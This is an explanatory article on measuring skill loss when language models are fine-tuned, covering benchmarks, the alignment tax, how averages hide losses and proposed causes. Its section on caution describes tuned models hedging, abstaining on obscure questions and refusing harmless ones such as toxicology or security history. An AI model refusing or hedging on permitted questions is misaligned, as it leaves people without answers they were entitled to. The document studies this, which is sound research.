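# Measuring which skills a language model loses in fine-tuning

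## Base models, tuned models and what counts as a skill

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers train one in two phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model. Post-training, which covers all the training after that, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and answers questions. Each step of post-training is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further, on far less data and towards a narrower goal.

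Fine-tuning changes the parameters that pretraining set, which can weaken abilities the base model had. An average over many tests can miss this, because a rise in question answering may offset a fall in translation. To find such losses, evaluators test abilities separately before and after tuning, then work out which differences are real.

### What each stage of training uses

Pretraining uses passages of ordinary text. If a web page contains the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon", the model receives "The ferry leaves at", and training raises the probability it assigns to "noon". This objective stayed the same while models grew from 1.5 billion parameters to several hundred billion (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). It favours likely text over correct or useful text, so a base model continues a document,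 which is not always what its user wants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments. This is a reasonable continuation, since a page with one writing exercise often has several.

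Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with answers to imitate. In the work of Ouyang and colleagues, a typical prompt is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", and paid labelers wrote the answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now the text is a good answer. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts, which is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. When the prompts are instructions, as they are here, SFT is also called instruction tuning.

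Preference tuning relies on judgements about which answers are better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers rank several answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. Developers use these pairs to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a single number and learns to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this last step, so the labelers' rankings affected the language model only through the reward model's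 scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. For example, the prompt might be "Explain to a child why the sky is blue", with a preferred answer in two plain sentences and a rejected answer full of equations. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, although both could be correct.

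Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces human judgement with a program. Srivastava and Aggarwal call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In an invented example, the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the stored result is 408. The model writes several solutions, and a checker rewards those that end in 408. A programming item would be a description of a function and tests that the code must pass. Neither item contains a worked solution to copy, so the model can reach the answer in any way the checker accepts.

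A finished assistant may have gone through all of these stages. Comparing it with its base model measures their combined effect. To attribute a lost skill to one stage, an evaluator needs the models from just before and just after that stage.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. For many benchmarks the model does not have to write anything. HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, gives the start of a description and four possible continuations. In one item a woman and a man do acrobatic jumps on water skis and an empty boat sails by; among the continuations, a person surfs on the waves that the boat makes, and some people do half jumps in the river. The evaluator attaches each continuation in turn to the description and reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. The usual score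 for a continuation a of n tokens, after a question or opening q, is its average log probability per token:

(1/n) × [log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

The continuation with the highest value counts as the model's choice. (The appendix of Ouyang and colleagues' paper has "lowest", which must be a slip, since that rule would select the least likely continuation.) Dividing by n keeps long continuations from losing because of their length, since every further token lowers the total. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021), used a different rule, log [P(a | q) / P(a)], which discounts an answer that would be probable whatever the question. The choice of rule made a significant difference to performance on that paper's own evaluations.

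Other benchmarks require a written answer. DROP is a reading test whose questions require some counting or arithmetic. One passage lists the share of a city's population in each age group, the question is which group had the second most people, and the target answer is "25 to 44". Ouyang and colleagues let the model write its most probable answer, cut it off at the first line break, and compared the remaining text with the target using F1, which measures shared words. If a model writes "25 to 44 years of age", then by a simple word count three of its six words are in the target (a precision of 1/2) and all three target words are in the answer (a recall of 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 2/3. Translation tests similarly use BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

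Such rules give low scores to some correct answers. The longer reply about the age groups is correct but lost a third of its marks, and a model that opened with a polite sentence and a line break would score zero.

### Skills, slices and rarity

A skill here is an ability that a defined set of test questions, called a slice, is meant to measure. For example, reading a passage and calculating from it is a skill. Its slice could be DROP's 9,536 questions, or an evaluator could divide them into smaller slices, such as questions about dates and questions about quantities. A slice's score also depends on things other than the skill, such as the length of a model's answers, so it can change when the skill has not. An aggregate score is a single number that averages results over many questions or benchmarks.

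A rare skill is one that few users, few training examples or few benchmark questions call for, and a skill can be rare by one of these measures but common by another. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers had sent, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, and classification and question answering only about 18%. Public benchmarks favor classification and question answering, because a program can easily mark a classification. Their training prompts were also over 96% English, so following an instruction in Swedish is a rare skill in that data, even though it is common in Sweden.

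Long-tail knowledge consists of facts that appear in few pretraining documents. For example, the builder of a village bridge may be named in perhaps two documents, while the capital of France is named in a vast number. Evaluators can seldom observe directly how often a fact appeared in pretraining.

### What a test can register

A low score on a slice may mean that the model cannot do the task, that it can but does something else unless the prompt steers it, or that it does the task but presents the result in a form that the marking rule rejects. The prompt, examples, format and sampling method, together called elicitation, determine whether a test mostly measures what the model can do when well prompted, what it does by default, or whether it follows the required format.

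In the DROP scores that Ouyang and colleagues published for their largest models (175 billion parameters), the SFT model did as well as GPT-3, its base model, only when the prompt included worked examples. With four worked passages before the question to show what an answer should look like, GPT-3 scored 35.3 and the SFT model 35.9. Without examples, they scored 27.5 and 15.8, a gap that could be mistaken for the loss of almost half a skill. One plausible reason for the gap is that SFT had made the model's answers longer, which F1 penalizes, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

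Default behaviour can also make a tuned model look more skilled than it is. The same researchers' models trained with SFT and RLHF are called InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3), but in only 71% (±4) when GPT-3's prompt included examples to make it follow instructions. Some of tuning's benefit was therefore a change in default behaviour that a good prompt could partly reproduce. The new default is also not always better. When asked what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge because their instructions told labelers to reward humility. A marker would probably fail that answer, but it is poor evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge of physics.

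Askell and colleagues tested whether a long prompt describing a helpful assistant lowered scores on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. The prompt lowered scores slightly, but changing the format of the test questions affected them far more.

### The alignment tax

Much of the research on skill loss began as work on the "alignment tax". An Alignment Forum encyclopedia entry by markovial and Dakara defines this as the extra cost of an aligned AI system (roughly, one that behaves as people want) over an unaligned one, including developer time, computing power and lower performance. Only lower performance matters for measuring skills. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits the researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing the term.

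Askell and colleagues were early to look for an alignment tax in language models, and they found little in large ones. When given a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with an assistant, small models wrote worse code, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote slightly better code. But the prompt was a light intervention, and they cautioned that stronger ones might impair skills more.

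RLHF did more damage. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it lowered GPT-3's scores on several public language tests, and that mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage reduced the losses. The table shows some of their scores for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
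|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | Answer from a passage, or reply that the answer is not there | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | Answer by reasoning over a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | Translate a sentence | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | Choose the likeliest continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (% correct) | Decide whether a passage supports a conclusion | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

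The losses were very uneven. Translation scores fell by a third and HellaSwag by about three points, while RTE rose, though it has only 277 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The repair was uneven too. It brought SQuAD back to its old level but left translation three points short. It also looks much weaker without worked examples in the prompt. On DROP, GPT-3 then scored 27.5, the model after plain RLHF 13.1, and the repaired model only 15.2. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model would be a simpler remedy, but on the smallest model, even a hundred times the default penalty did not undo the losses.

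Ouyang and colleagues measured the tax against the base model, but later work has not always done so. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) used similar tests on a smaller open model, OpenLLaMA-3B, but compared the model after RLHF with the same model after instruction tuning. That comparison leaves out any loss from instruction tuning itself, which may not be small. In the 2022 results, SFT alone lowered GPT-3's translation score from 39.9 to 35.1. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) describes the tax as the forgetting of pretrained abilities through RLHF. But a lower score may have another cause, since the SFT model recovered on DROP once it was given worked examples.

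The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines the tax more carefully. There is a performance tax on a capability if the aligned model performs worse on it than the unaligned model. The tax is defined separately for each capability, and it can be negative, as it was for RTE. Researchers have since moved from asking whether there is a tax to asking which skills it affects, and *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) studies a version of that question for languages.

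## How an average score hides a loss

An average score can hide the loss of a skill in four ways. Gains on skills with many questions can outweigh losses on skills with few. Within one group of questions, newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. The test may have no questions on the lost skill, or only questions so easy that the weakened model still answers them correctly.

### Large slices outweigh small ones

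Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same 1,000 questions before and after fine-tuning. The questions cover five skills, one of which is understanding a low-resource language (one with little text to train on).

| Skill | Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 400 | 240 (60%) | 272 (68%) | +32 |
| General knowledge | 300 | 210 (70%) | 213 (71%) | +3 |
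| Reading | 200 | 160 (80%) | 162 (81%) | +2 |
| Low-resource language | 60 | 36 (60%) | 24 (40%) | −12 |
| Obscure facts | 40 | 20 (50%) | 12 (30%) | −8 |
| **All questions** | 1,000 | 666 (66.6%) | 683 (68.3%) | +17 |
| **Equal-weight mean of the five skills** | | 64% | 58% | |

The total score rises by 1.7 points, although the model gets a third fewer answers right in the low-resource language and two fifths fewer on obscure facts. It loses 20 correct answers across those two areas but gains 32 in mathematics alone.

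If the evaluator averages the five percentages instead, the score falls by six points. The answers are the same in both cases, and only the weights differ. When skill s has weight w_s and its score changes by Δ_s, the average changes by

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄ + w₅Δ₅

If every question counts equally, the five skills have weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, and the average changes by 3.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 1.2 − 0.8 = +1.7. Giving each skill a weight of 0.2 instead changes the average by 0.2 × (8 + 1 + 1 − 20 − 20) = −6. If the three skills with the most questions keep the same weights relative to one another, the average falls when the other two together make up more than about 17% of the total weight.

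Weighting by questions counts a skill more heavily just because someone wrote more questions about it. Equal weighting depends on how the evaluator divides the skills. If the evaluator had divided mathematics into five branches, each of which rose by eight points, there would be nine skills and their equal-weight mean would rise by 0.2 points. An evaluator could also weight skills by how often users need them, but then rare skills would count for very little.

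Neither average shows which skills got worse. A six-point fall in the mean of five skills could come from every skill falling by six points or from one falling by thirty. Equal weighting can also hide a loss. If mathematics had fallen by eight points and the low-resource language had risen by ten, with no other change, the equal-weight mean would have risen by 0.4 points, even though the model had 32 fewer correct answers in mathematics and only six more in the language.

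Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) complain in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*, that researchers seldom explain such choices. Their example is BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models, whose leaderboard counts a task about understanding sports as much as one about causal reasoning. They also describe a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

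### Lost and gained answers cancel within a slice

Even when the total is divided into five skills, each skill's score is still an average. In the example, general knowledge rose from 210 correct answers out of 300 to 213, or 71%. The model could have reached that score by keeping all 210 and gaining three, or by correcting all 90 of its wrong answers and losing 87 of the original 210.

Some of this turnover means little, because a model that is unsure of an answer may get it right on one run and wrong on the next. It matters more when the lost answers have something in common. If most of them concern events before 1900, for example, the model may have lost some knowledge of history while gaining in geography, and the evaluator has used a slice too broad to show the two changes separately.

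Burnell and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, although it compares an AI system with people rather than a model with its earlier version. The system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, but it missed several cancers that all six had found. The researchers could not easily explain those errors, and nobody would have known about them from the overall results.

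### The test leaves the skill out

If the evaluator drops the low-resource language and the obscure facts from the example, 900 questions remain. On these, fine-tuning raises the share of correct answers from 67.8% to 71.9% and the equal-weight mean of the three remaining skills from 70% to 73.3%. Both averages now show an improvement, which may make the evaluator more confident than before, even though the evaluation covers fewer skills.

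Research on skill loss often leaves some skills untested. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a set of tests for changes after tuning, tallied what 13 earlier studies had measured. Nine had tested the knowledge stored in the model, but none had tested tool use, keeping to commitments over several turns of a conversation, or citing sources correctly. The tally uses the researchers' own list of 14 abilities, so it was likely to favour their tests, but it shows how often studies of "forgetting" have focused on factual knowledge.

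### The test is too easy

A test can also cover the right skill and miss the loss. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, makes this easy to see. In it, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Suppose that tuning lowers a model's ability from 4 to 3. On questions of difficulty 0, its score falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, which an evaluator might ignore. On questions of difficulty 3.5, the same loss of ability lowers the score from 62% to 38%. Very hard questions are as uninformative as easy ones. At difficulty 8, the score falls from 1.8% to 0.7%, and on a multiple-choice test lucky guesses would hide even that drop. Language models do not have a single ability that fits on one scale, but a test of a real skill is also poor at detecting losses when its questions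 are very easy or very hard.

### GPT-4's exam results

One comparison shows how much individual exam scores can change while their average stays nearly the same. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with GPT-4 after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. Both versions had worked examples in the prompt. The base model averaged 73.7%, and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability.

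The individual exams moved far more than the average. Fifteen scores fell and thirteen rose, and the mean size of the change, ignoring its direction, was 5.5 points. These are some of the larger changes (AP exams are college-level exams that American pupils take at school):

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 |
| US National Chemistry Olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% | +11.6 |
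| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 83.3% | 76.7% | −6.6 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 |

The exams are too short to show that RLHF improved GPT-4's chemistry and damaged its economics, even though both chemistry scores rose and both economics scores fell. Several exams have about 60 questions, so the fall in microeconomics amounts to about eight answers. If two models each had a 75% chance of answering every one of 60 questions correctly, their scores would differ by about six points on average through luck alone. That estimate is too high for GPT-4, because both versions answered the same questions and would tend to agree on the easiest and hardest. Still, it is close enough to 5.5 that much of the table may be noise.

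The averages therefore support a narrower conclusion than OpenAI's: RLHF did not cause a general decline in answering multiple-choice exam questions. It may still have weakened particular abilities, and some of the exams could not have shown it. On the AMC 12, a mathematics competition with five options per question, the base model scored 20%, the same as guessing, so it had no measurable skill there to lose.

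The comparison also excluded written answers, because OpenAI's way of collecting them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The exam scores counted only the option chosen, so they could not show a change in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. Elsewhere in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI found that the base model was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and that post-training significantly reduced its calibration.

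OpenAI published the score for every exam, but others left out those details when they repeated the result. *Creating Large Language Model Resistant Exams* (2023), which offers guidelines to people who set exams, says RLHF had "no significant impact" on the model's exam abilities and mentions only that the versions with and without RLHF did equally well on average.

### A model tuned on legal text

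A more recent case shows a larger loss. Thede and colleagues further trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. But its multilingual robustness, or how well it keeps its skills in other languages, fell by 16.4%. An evaluator who ran only MMLU-Pro and IFEval, two very common choices, would have seen a slight improvement.

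These percentages are relative to the model's score before the legal training. A drop of 16.4% would take a score of 80% to about 67%, a loss of 13 points. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the figures leave out anything lost at that stage.

The multilingual score is itself an average of results on school mathematics problems in ten languages and reading questions in six. The languages include German, Spanish, Swahili and Telugu. A fall of 16.4% could be a moderate decline in all of them or a collapse in two or three, so a law firm with clients in Spain would want to see the Spanish results separately. The same researchers report that the model's verbosity fell by 4.3%, but this isn't necessarily a loss, since a shorter answer may be better.

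### What averages do well

Averages are still useful. They let a reader compare systems at a glance, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, and they are much less noisy than scores on small slices. The standard error of a score measures how far it is likely to vary by chance. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the invented example, the initial score on all 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.5 points. For the 40 obscure facts it is 7.9 points, so the drop from 50% to 30% is weaker evidence of a loss than it looks, but it is still a concern.

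Averages also make it harder to report selectively. When results are split into 20 slices, a critic can usually find one that fell and a developer can usually find several that rose. Even if tuning changed nothing, 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. To guard against this, Burnell and colleagues recommend using large and varied sets of questions, correcting statistically for the number of comparisons, and choosing the important features beforehand where possible.

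But an average prevents selective reporting only if the evaluator fixes the questions and weights before seeing the results. In the invented example, an evaluator who chooses between the two averages afterwards can report either a gain of 1.7 points or a loss of 6.

Averaging is also useful for scoring individual abilities. Thede and colleagues argue against a single overall score, but they still combine several tests into a score for each ability because the combined scores are more stable. They keep the separate test results so that they can see what changed when a combined score moves. When the score for citing sources fell, for instance, they could see that the models still used the right citation format but more often cited the wrong source.

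### Correlation across models

Another argument for averages is that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, because larger models with more and better training tend to improve at nearly everything. If scores are so strongly correlated, a few tests should be enough to show how a model compares with others, and separate scores for dozens of skills would mostly be redundant.

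This argument doesn't apply to one model before and after tuning, though it is reasonable when the models are far apart. Among children aged five to fifteen, reading ability and running speed are strongly correlated because both increase with age. But a child who breaks a leg will run more slowly and read as well as before. The correlation comes from age differences between children, so it doesn't show how an injury affects one child.

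A little algebra shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that a model's score on each test is the sum of a general level, which is the same for all tests, and a part specific to that test. If the general level varies between models with a standard deviation of σ_g and the specific parts vary independently with a standard deviation of σ_e, the correlation between two tests is

σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_e²)

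Across a varied set of models, σ_g might be 15 points and σ_e 5 points, which gives a correlation of 0.90 between scores. The same formula applies to the changes that tuning causes, but tuning may shift the general level by much less than the difference between a small model and a large one. If those shifts have a standard deviation of 2 points and the specific changes have one of 5 points, the correlation between changes is only 0.14. These numbers are invented, but they show that scores can be strongly correlated even when changes are almost uncorrelated.

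For every pair of abilities in their suite, Thede and colleagues checked whether the tuned models that lost more of one also lost more of the other. Ignoring sign, the median correlation was 0.21, 67% of the pairs had a correlation below 0.3, and only 5% were highly correlated. This suggests that knowing a model kept its factual knowledge is little help in predicting whether it kept its Swahili.

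The true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.21. Random error in the measured changes pulls correlations towards zero, and some measures, such as verbosity and formatting, are habits that nobody would expect to change along with mathematical skill. The data also come from only seven models in three families, each tuned in a few ways for law or medicine. Even so, a stable average could replace the separate tests only if the correlations were far higher.

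A correlation across models justifies using an average to choose between very different models, or to catch a training run that has damaged the model as a whole. If a faulty run lowers the general level by 20 points, scores on nearly every test will drop.

### Reporting every answer

A table of scores by skill shows losses in small parts of a test, but not which answers changed. An evaluator needs the result for each question to see that. OpenAI's exam table shows that GPT-4 answered about eight fewer microeconomics questions correctly after RLHF, but an outsider cannot tell whether it lost eight correct answers and gained none, or lost fourteen and gained six.

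Burnell and colleagues call on researchers to publish each system's result on every question, along with information about the question, such as its correct answer and any labels describing its features. They also ask researchers to break down scores by features likely to affect performance, to explain how they combined the scores, and to design benchmarks around specific abilities. With results for each question, a reader can apply different weights, group the questions differently, and count the correct answers lost and gained in fine-tuning without running the models again. If nobody has labelled the questions, others can add labels later, provided the questions are available.

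The practice was rare when they wrote. They cite a 2018 analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo, which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. Preparing the files takes work that earns researchers little credit, and some fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish a discovery first. But it is possible on a large scale, as the developers of HELM, a broad benchmark for language models, showed by releasing the result of every question for a variety of models.

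Published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would make the test worthless. An evaluator who needs to keep the questions secret can still release a file that lists a code for each question, the skill it tests, and whether each model answered it correctly. Readers can use this file to check every average and count every lost answer, but not to judge the quality of the questions.

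## Why preference tuning can remove some skills and spare others

An evaluator cannot test every skill, so it helps to know which ones preference tuning is likely to damage. Researchers have proposed several causes of this damage, and each would affect different skills. Most of the evidence for these causes is indirect, and some recent work suggests that reinforcement learning protects skills the model already has.

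### What the training maximizes

In RLHF, the model writes an answer y to a prompt x, and training changes the model so as to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The reward r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer, and E stands for the average over the training prompts and the answers that π writes to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. For one prompt it is the sum, over all possible answers y, of

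π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

and the objective uses its average over the training prompts. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The positive number β sets the price of drifting.

The best possible π for this objective has a simple form, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write as

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

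An answer's new probability is thus proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO has the same optimum because its loss is derived from this formula.

Suppose a prompt has two equally correct answers. The reference model gives the conventional one a probability of 0.7 and the unusual one 0.3, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, exp(1/0.5) is 7.39, so the conventional answer's weight rises to 0.7 × 7.39 = 5.17, while the unusual one's stays at 0.3. The unusual answer's probability falls to 0.3/5.47, or about 5.5%. At β = 0.2, it falls to about 0.3%. An accuracy test would not detect this drop, because both answers are correct.

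Accuracy falls when the answer with the lower reward is the only correct one. Suppose the reference model gives a correct but obscure answer a probability of 0.6 and a plausible wrong one 0.4, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the correct answer's probability drops to 0.17. The wrong answer's reward only has to be higher by β × log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.2, for it to become as likely as the correct one, and any larger gap makes it more likely.

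If all answers to a prompt have the same reward, the formula leaves their probabilities unchanged. But it treats each prompt separately, as if a model could change its answers to one without affecting its answers to the others. Models use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on requests for career advice can change how a model translates French, even if no translation received a reward. The formula also describes the optimum, and developers stop training before reaching it. It is therefore a guide to losses on prompts like those in training, but it doesn't explain losses on other prompts.

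### Raters prefer familiar text

People who compare answers may favour familiar wording, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias and gives it as the reason answers become less varied after RLHF and DPO.

The formula shows why a slight reward bias toward text that is likely under the reference model could matter. Suppose the reward is an answer's true quality plus α × log π_ref(y | x). Among answers of equal quality, the optimal probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y | x) raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3, and the unusual answer's probability falls from 30% to 7%, although its reward is only 0.17 lower.

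If this is the cause, the skills most at risk are those where a good answer looks odd, such as writing in dialect, imitating an old prose style or finding an unconventional proof. Short factual answers should be safer, because raters can check them and have little style to judge.

The evidence is weak because the *Guide* is a secondary source and reduced variety has other possible causes. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that were supposed to choose evenly among options gave the same one in over 94% of calls, but SFT could cause that without any raters. A better test would compare tuning with two reward models, one trained on ordinary preference pairs and one on pairs whose answers were equally probable under the reference model. If both reduced variety equally, raters' preference for familiar answers would not be the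 explanation.

### The reward model has seen few examples of the skill

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and most of them concern common requests. *Relic* (2025), which proposes a way to improve reward models for Indic languages, measured this problem in Bodo, Manipuri, Santali and Odia. It translated prompts and answers into these languages and checked how often two reward models scored the preferred answer higher. Accuracy was mostly around 50%, which is chance level, and was lower in some Santali and Manipuri tests.

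Random rewards pull accuracy on two-answer questions towards 50%, so they harm skills the model was already good at. Suppose the reference model answers a kind of question correctly 90% of the time, and the reward model scores the right or the wrong answer 1 point higher at random. At β = 0.5, the chance of a correct answer rises to 98.5% on half the questions and falls to 55% on the other half, for an average of 77%. The same noise would raise accuracy from 10% to 23%.

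If a poor reward model is the cause, the losses should be in skills that appear in the training prompts but that the reward model cannot score reliably. If there are no Santali prompts, the reward model never scores a Santali answer, so any loss in Santali must have another cause. A poor reward model also cannot explain a loss after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, because that training does not use a reward model.

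An evaluator with access to the reward model can easily test this explanation by collecting pairs of right and wrong answers for each skill and counting how often the reward model scores the right answer higher. If the skills on which the reward model is least accurate declined no more than the others, that would count against the explanation.

### The model takes the prompt for a different task

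Many prompts are ambiguous. If a prompt lists English sentences with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English sentence, the expected response is a translation, but a chat assistant might comment on the list instead. Chen and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan that forgetting happens when a model infers the wrong task from a prompt. If so, a well-chosen prompt can bring the skill back.

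The probability of a correct answer is then roughly the probability that the model infers the right task times the probability that it performs that task correctly. Suppose a base model treats the list as a translation exercise 80% of the time and as a conversation 20% of the time. If tuning makes conversation 20 times likelier relative to translation, the odds of translation fall from 4 to 0.2, and its probability falls from 80% to 17%. The translation score would drop sharply even if the model could still translate as well as before.

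This puts skills at risk when their test prompts are terse or resemble the conversations used in tuning. A clear instruction or several worked examples should shrink the loss, as worked examples did for Ouyang and colleagues' SFT model on DROP. A loss that persisted under every reasonable prompt would count against this explanation. (How to tell suppressed skills from erased ones is the subject of a later section.)

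### Common tasks change parameters that rare skills use

Skills in a neural network share parameters, so an update that improves one answer can disturb others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, gives a reason why rare knowledge might be affected most. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and rare ones overlap more and are easier to overwrite. The survey bases this claim on theoretical work by others.

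In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that shared parameters matter. They used reinforcement learning to train a model that handles images and text on five tasks in turn: questions from medical books, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. After each task, they marked the parameters that had changed most and penalized later changes to them. Mean accuracy on the five tasks at the end was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% without the penalty and 56.2% when the penalty applied to an equal number of randomly chosen parameters. The penalty also helped with abilities the model had before this training. On eleven other benchmarks, the model averaged 59.5% at the start, 50.9% after training without the penalty and 64.3% after training with it.

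The results in *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) appear to conflict with this. Chaudhury copied internal activations from a tuned one-billion-parameter Llama model into its base model, one layer at a time, and measured how far this shifted the base model towards answers that people preferred. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, and four directions in one layer's activations reproduced nearly all of it. If tuning works through so small a part of the network, most skills might escape damage.

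But the study used one pair of models and 80 preference pairs, and Chaudhury says supervised fine-tuning produced the tuned model. The study located where the preferred behaviour arises but didn't test which other skills depend on the same layers. A narrow change to a layer that many skills use could still damage many of them.

If interference causes the losses, a better prompt should not repair them, and they should appear especially on skills that tuning never exercises. To test whether rarity matters, an evaluator would have to compare rare and common skills that had similar scores before tuning, using questions of similar difficulty. If both groups' scores fell equally, that would be evidence against the claim that rare skills are more vulnerable, although interference might still occur.

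### Caution spreads to harmless questions

Preference tuning teaches models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid confident errors, and models can apply both habits to other requests too. According to Badhe and colleagues, tuned models hedge or abstain on obscure questions and refuse some obscure but harmless ones. They again cite other papers for this and took no measurements of their own.

Abstaining can be the best policy under a reasonable reward. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, a model that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should abstain whenever p is below one half. Suppose it has a 40% chance of being right on each of 200 questions about minor historical figures. Before tuning, it answers them all and gets about 80 right. After ideal tuning, it abstains on all 200 and gets none right, although it would still get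 about 80 right if it answered.

The skills at risk are recalling obscure facts and answering harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as questions about toxicology, computer security or the history of explosives. To check whether caution caused the losses, an evaluator can sort the lost answers into refusals, hedged replies and plain errors, since caution cannot explain a confident wrong answer. Badhe and colleagues report that models often respond to rare topics with fluent falsehoods, so an evaluator should expect to find confident errors as well as refusals and hedging.

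### Why reinforcement learning might protect old skills

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning does much less damage than SFT. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured their accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. They ran SFT on correct answers written by a larger model, and reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. Negative losses are small improvements.

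| Task trained on | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: mean loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: mean loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

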